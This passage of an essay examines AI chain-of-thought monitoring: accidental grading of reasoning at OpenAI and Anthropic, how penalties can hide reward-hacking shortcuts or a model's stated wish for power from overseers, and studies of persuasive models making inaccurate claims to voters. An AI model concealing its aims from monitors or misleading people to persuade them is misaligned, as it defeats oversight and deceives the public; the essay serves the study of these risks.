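Findings from released models are more reassuring. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the graders used to train its recent models could see the models' reasoning, which it had meant to prevent. Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed a draft of OpenAI's report in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. The graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. When OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error, its monitorability score was no different.

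This is consistent with Google's result. A grader that sees the reasoning penalises it only if the reasoning changes the score. In the formula R − λP, where λ is the weight on the penalty, λ seems to have been close to zero for OpenAI's graders, whereas the pressure in Google's run was strong enough to change what the model wrote. The affected grader was also used in only 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, another of the models.

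Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. It still worries about rare thoughts. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those, that would be 15 attempts in every million. This is too few to show up in the average scores, but training runs are so large that it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood Research expected the reasoning to reveal harmful actions about as well as before. Overseers would mainly have lost a chance to learn about the model's aims.

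Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed the reasoning to scoring in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research thinks a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught it. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. An outside inspector of training records could therefore catch widespread errors by checking a small random sample, but would need automated searches to find rare ones.

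Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even when graders never see it. Because the same weights produce reasoning and answers, training for clean-looking answers can also make the reasoning look cleaner. A model trained on an earlier model's text may also inherit that model's habits. Redwood Research suspects that these effects could matter more than graders seeing the reasoning by accident, and warns against concentrating too much on such accidents. A law that only forbade scoring the reasoning would not prevent these effects.

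### Scores that may improve reasoning

Korbak and colleagues discuss process supervision, in which a developer scores the steps of a model's reasoning as well as the result. The developer could then correct a bad method even when the model gets the right answer, for example by teaching the flood model to check the date of its rainfall figures. This could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge, but it could also make the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the model decides. If process supervision made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

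Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a score designed to improve monitorability. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, using a quantity called mutual information:

I = H(output) − H(output given the reasoning)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the flood model rates barriers safe half the time and unsafe half the time, a reader who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about the verdict. If the reasoning lets her predict the verdict correctly 90% of the time, whether it is safe or unsafe, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The reasoning has then given her about 0.53 bits of information, compared with 0 if she still had to guess.

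Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without this problem.

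Unlike the penalty on copying, this score doesn't disfavour any particular thought. If the flood model copies a forecast, reasoning that admits it can score better than reasoning that hides it. The score also doesn't favour any verdict on the barrier, so the residents have much less reason to object to it. But it rewards reasoning that matches the output, whether or not either is correct. A model could explain its verdict perfectly and still be wrong because both rest on rainfall figures from 1990. It could also write reasons that predict the verdict but didn't produce it. The method may help a reader find mistakes, but only if they look for them.

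### The overseer's own reason not to punish thoughts

Mill's charge that censors assume their own infallibility has no force against a developer who is right that copying forecasts is bad. But the evidence on penalties gives the developer a different reason not to penalise an AI for thinking about copying. The thought warns the overseer, and a penalty may remove that warning without stopping the copying.

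Google's figures suggest how much a penalty would have to reduce shortcuts to be worth this risk. Suppose an overseer catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, she misses about 11 in every 100. If a penalty raises that share to 36.4%, it must also cut the total by about 69%, from 100 to 31, for her to miss no more than before. In Google's run, the signs of shortcuts became more common. A penalty that eliminated nearly all shortcuts would still be worth using. Before relying on one, an overseer would need to measure the model's behaviour separately from its reasoning, because the penalty distorts the reasoning.

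This reason applies whoever the overseer is, and it supports continuing to read the reasoning, since preserving the warnings is of little use if nobody reads them. An engineer who finds a bad plan in the flood model's reasoning can block the action, fix the faulty task or data, or ask the developer to return to an earlier version. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier version when monitorability declines during training. These responses can still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, so the overseer should keep testing whether it remains informative.

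Wider access to reasoning could also lead developers to penalise it. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show users the chain of thought so that users could report problems. They made no recommendation, because showing it might put developers under pressure to make the reasoning look safe and keep out anything embarrassing. The flood model's developer has already given in to complaints about conclusions, and might do the same with complaints about a stray remark in the reasoning. A law that lets the council's engineer read that reasoning should therefore also limit the developer's freedom to penalise what she finds there.

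## What AI deliberation contributes to knowledge and to public decisions

Limits on what developers may do to a model's reasoning make the model harder to improve, so the public has reason to accept them only if it gets something in return. Mill's argument applies to AI models only if they supply true ideas, or at least ideas that people wouldn't otherwise have considered, and Meiklejohn's applies only if they help voters understand the questions they are deciding. Researchers have tested models on both, though some tests are much more informative than others.

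### Proofs that stand on their own

The best evidence that AI models can discover truths comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They describe progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, so the model wasn't just repeating published answers.

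The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. It broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Three is a tiny share, but one day isn't long enough to check the rest.

Computers can do much of that checking. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code for this purpose. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, so it would reject a step with the wrong sign. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different problem.

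We can do all of this checking, and trust the theorem, without reading the model's chain of thought. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the model needed or on whether its developer had penalised some of its reasoning. These results therefore give us no reason to keep a model's reasoning private.

A penalty could still matter earlier, by stopping the model from trying an approach that would have worked. We can't tell from a list of successes how many of them a penalty would have prevented. The model didn't solve most of the 4,000 problems, but its reasoning on those might also be worth reading, because mathematicians could learn which approaches it had ruled out.

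AI has had its clearest success in mathematics, which Mill treated as an exception because he thought free discussion mattered least there. The flood barrier is a harder case, because a program can't check whether its concrete will hold the way it can check a proof.

### Forecasts that events can test

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but later events usually show whether it was right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then made a team forecast by combining the forecasts of the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions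 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

When an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots had said 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots would score about −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03, which is as bad as always giving a 41% chance to outcomes that the professionals rated at 50%. The average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer. That is like saying 49.9% instead of 50%, a gap small enough that it could easily be luck. Four individual professionals still outscored every bot.

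Other comparisons also indicate that the gap has nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This evidence is weakened by the institute's need to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he describes changing his mind when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second.

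A council could rely on such a record without reading any of the reasoning, much as patients rely on a surgeon's results. But building a record requires many questions that can be answered soon, and the council has only one barrier and few severe floods. The council also wants to know what will happen *if* a severe flood comes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts conditional questions like this first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

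Suppose one model gives the barrier a 5% chance of failing in a severe flood and another gives it 24%. If a severe flood comes and the barrier holds, the first model's estimate made this outcome 95% likely and the second's made it 76% likely. That favours the first model by a factor of only 1.25, so the council would need several more severe floods to learn which model to trust. An engineer who reads the two chains of thought might find the outdated rainfall figures in an afternoon. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful where neither a proof checker nor a track record can replace it.

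### Why eleven copies don't make a jury

Mill wanted people to hear many opinions as well as good ones. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gave a precise reason for consulting many people. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If three such judges make their mistakes independently, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

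0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. But if the eleven judges are identical copies that always give the same answer, their majority is right only 70% of the time. Their unanimous verdict looks far more convincing than one judge's opinion but contains no more information.

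Adding judges also makes the majority less accurate if each judge is usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between independent judges and identical copies. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

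N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their votes, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for copies. If ρ is 0.39, eleven voters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more voters barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a thousand questions about how pairs of sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth about two independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.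 The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by almost nothing.

The models' agreement was also poor evidence of truth. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. At least on this task, asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and the panel became equivalent to 1.9 independent voters, down from 2.2.

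Human panels came out about twice as independent as the models, but the comparison is uncertain because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers from the pooled responses. Some questions are also ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the human majority isn't always wrong.

Legal questions, which have firmer answers, show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a council that discarded every minority view would still often have discarded the right one, which is close to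 what Mill feared.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a study of more than three hundred language models in which errors were most strongly correlated among the larger and more accurate ones, even when different companies had built them. The forecasting tournaments also show that a bigger group isn't necessarily better. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

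### How alike models' ideas are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have varied ideas. Questions with one right answer can't measure this, so they collected open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these to 25 models and took 50 answers per request from each model, using settings meant to encourage variety.

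The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Models from rival companies sometimes produced identical phrases when describing a phone case.

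The study compared these figures with the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. That makes them look dramatic, but two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

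A later study partly reproduced the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such metaphors, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, and the rest used many different images. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the figure for rivers was about 90%.

A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may only be repeating our habits. To find out, somebody would have to ask a comparable group of people the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but didn't use the replies, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but leave open whether it is real.

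### Whether leaving models alone would make them more varied

Protecting AI deliberation would do more for Mill's purpose if it made models think differently from one another, but the evidence suggests it would have little such effect. The models in these studies were similar even though they came from competing companies and no authority had told those companies to make them agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data or from text that other models wrote, though they didn't test either explanation. If shared data is the cause, a rule against interfering with models wouldn't reduce the similarity.

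Some research that Jiang and colleagues cite points to a different cause, the later training in which developers reward the kinds of answers people prefer. Models might give more varied answers with less of this training. But it also teaches them to follow instructions, so giving it up would sacrifice too much usefulness for the sake of more varied metaphors.

People can also make models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective rewordings. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they were already producing. Using models trained on different data might increase variety more. Kohli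 estimates that halving the correlation between nine models to 0.20 would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent voters, up from 2.2.

If a government made every developer penalise the same line of thought, it would reduce variety, much as a ban on testing one treatment would among Zollman's simulated scientists. So the evidence on variety supports a rule against uniform penalties more than a general rule against interference.

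The cheapest source of independent judgment for a council is probably a person. Even an engineer who is less accurate than the council's flood model can help, because the cases where their answers differ are the ones worth testing. Suppose the model is right about barriers 80% of the time and the engineer 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Their answers match in 62% of cases (both right in 56%, both wrong in 6%), and matching answers are right about 90% of the time. In the other 38% of cases, the council can pay for a test of the concrete. If the test always settles the question, the council reaches the right answer in 56% + 38% = 94% of cases. If the council used a second copy of the model instead of the engineer, the two answers would always match, so the council would order no tests and be right only 80% of the time.

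AI is a source of ideas worth considering. It has found proofs that mathematicians lacked, and it forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters. But a group of AI models adds much less than its size suggests, and these results don't show that a model thinks better when nobody may inspect it.

### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Meiklejohn's argument concerns what voters come to understand, so a correct answer isn't enough. The best-known test of AI in group discussion is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the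 system helped them in four steps:

1. Each member of the group writes down her own opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the most widely acceptable ones.
4. The members judge these drafts and criticise the one they prefer, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

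Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The advantage is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, but the system could serve thousands of groups at once. Group members' views also tended to move closer together during the process. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority view. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly that was representative of the UK population.

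The experiment measured whether people agreed, not whether they were right. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believes that the barrier has new foundations, it will help them state that mistaken belief clearly. It also chooses drafts by predicting what people will endorse, and a softened flood warning may well win more support than a blunt one. In a real meeting, somebody would have to present the hydrologist's evidence before the drafting began.

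People must also be willing to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described public discussions to a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. They told some that AI would carry out tasks such as moderating, and told others that humans would. People were less willing to join a discussion that AI helped to run, and expected it to be of lower quality. They were reacting to a description, and might feel differently after trying it. But if the residents most suspicious of AI don't take part, a statement that pleases every participant may not represent the town's views.

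The Habermas Machine drafts statements, but the participants make the final decision because they can criticise a statement or vote it down. Its developers trained it to produce statements that people would accept, and the participants corrected it along the way, so its success did not come from freedom from interference.

### What makes a model persuasive

A model can play a more active part in public debate by arguing for one side. The largest study of this, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured people's agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared those a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

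Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The most effective instruction was to fill replies with facts and evidence. When the researchers combined methods to maximize persuasion, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who were initially opposed.

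The models changed people's minds by giving them information, which Meiklejohn might approve of at first sight. But when the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A voter who heard 20 factual claims in such a conversation would hear about six inaccurate ones and have no easy way to tell which.

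This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade people better than truths, since a model that has to produce a great many facts may run out of true ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model argued with 2,190 Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true. A model can therefore be both accurate and persuasive, at least when it is arguing for something true.

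In an election, candidates' supporters have a reason to use models whether or not the truth is on their side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates before elections in three countries. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects among opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. Voters on different sides might therefore get advice of different quality even if the models had the same instructions.

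These experiments probably overstate what a model could do in an ordinary campaign. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the model several minutes of attention, whereas a busy voter can close the window. A 10-point shift on an agreement scale also doesn't mean that 10% of people would change their votes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about two-fifths of the change remained after a month. But they also found that training for persuasion could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading developer's help.

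In these studies, training that rewarded persuasive replies made the replies less accurate, without anyone penalising the models' reasoning. A law that protected only the chain of thought wouldn't have prevented this. Hackenburg and colleagues found the problem by collecting the models' claims and checking them.

The evidence on public argument is therefore more mixed than the evidence on discovery. AI can help people state what they agree on and give voters information that changes their minds, but neither ability makes the information true. A town meeting could still benefit from a model's testimony about the barrier if residents treated it like testimony from an expert hired by one side. They would want to know who had instructed the model and what its training had rewarded, and they would want the council's engineer to check its figures before the vote.
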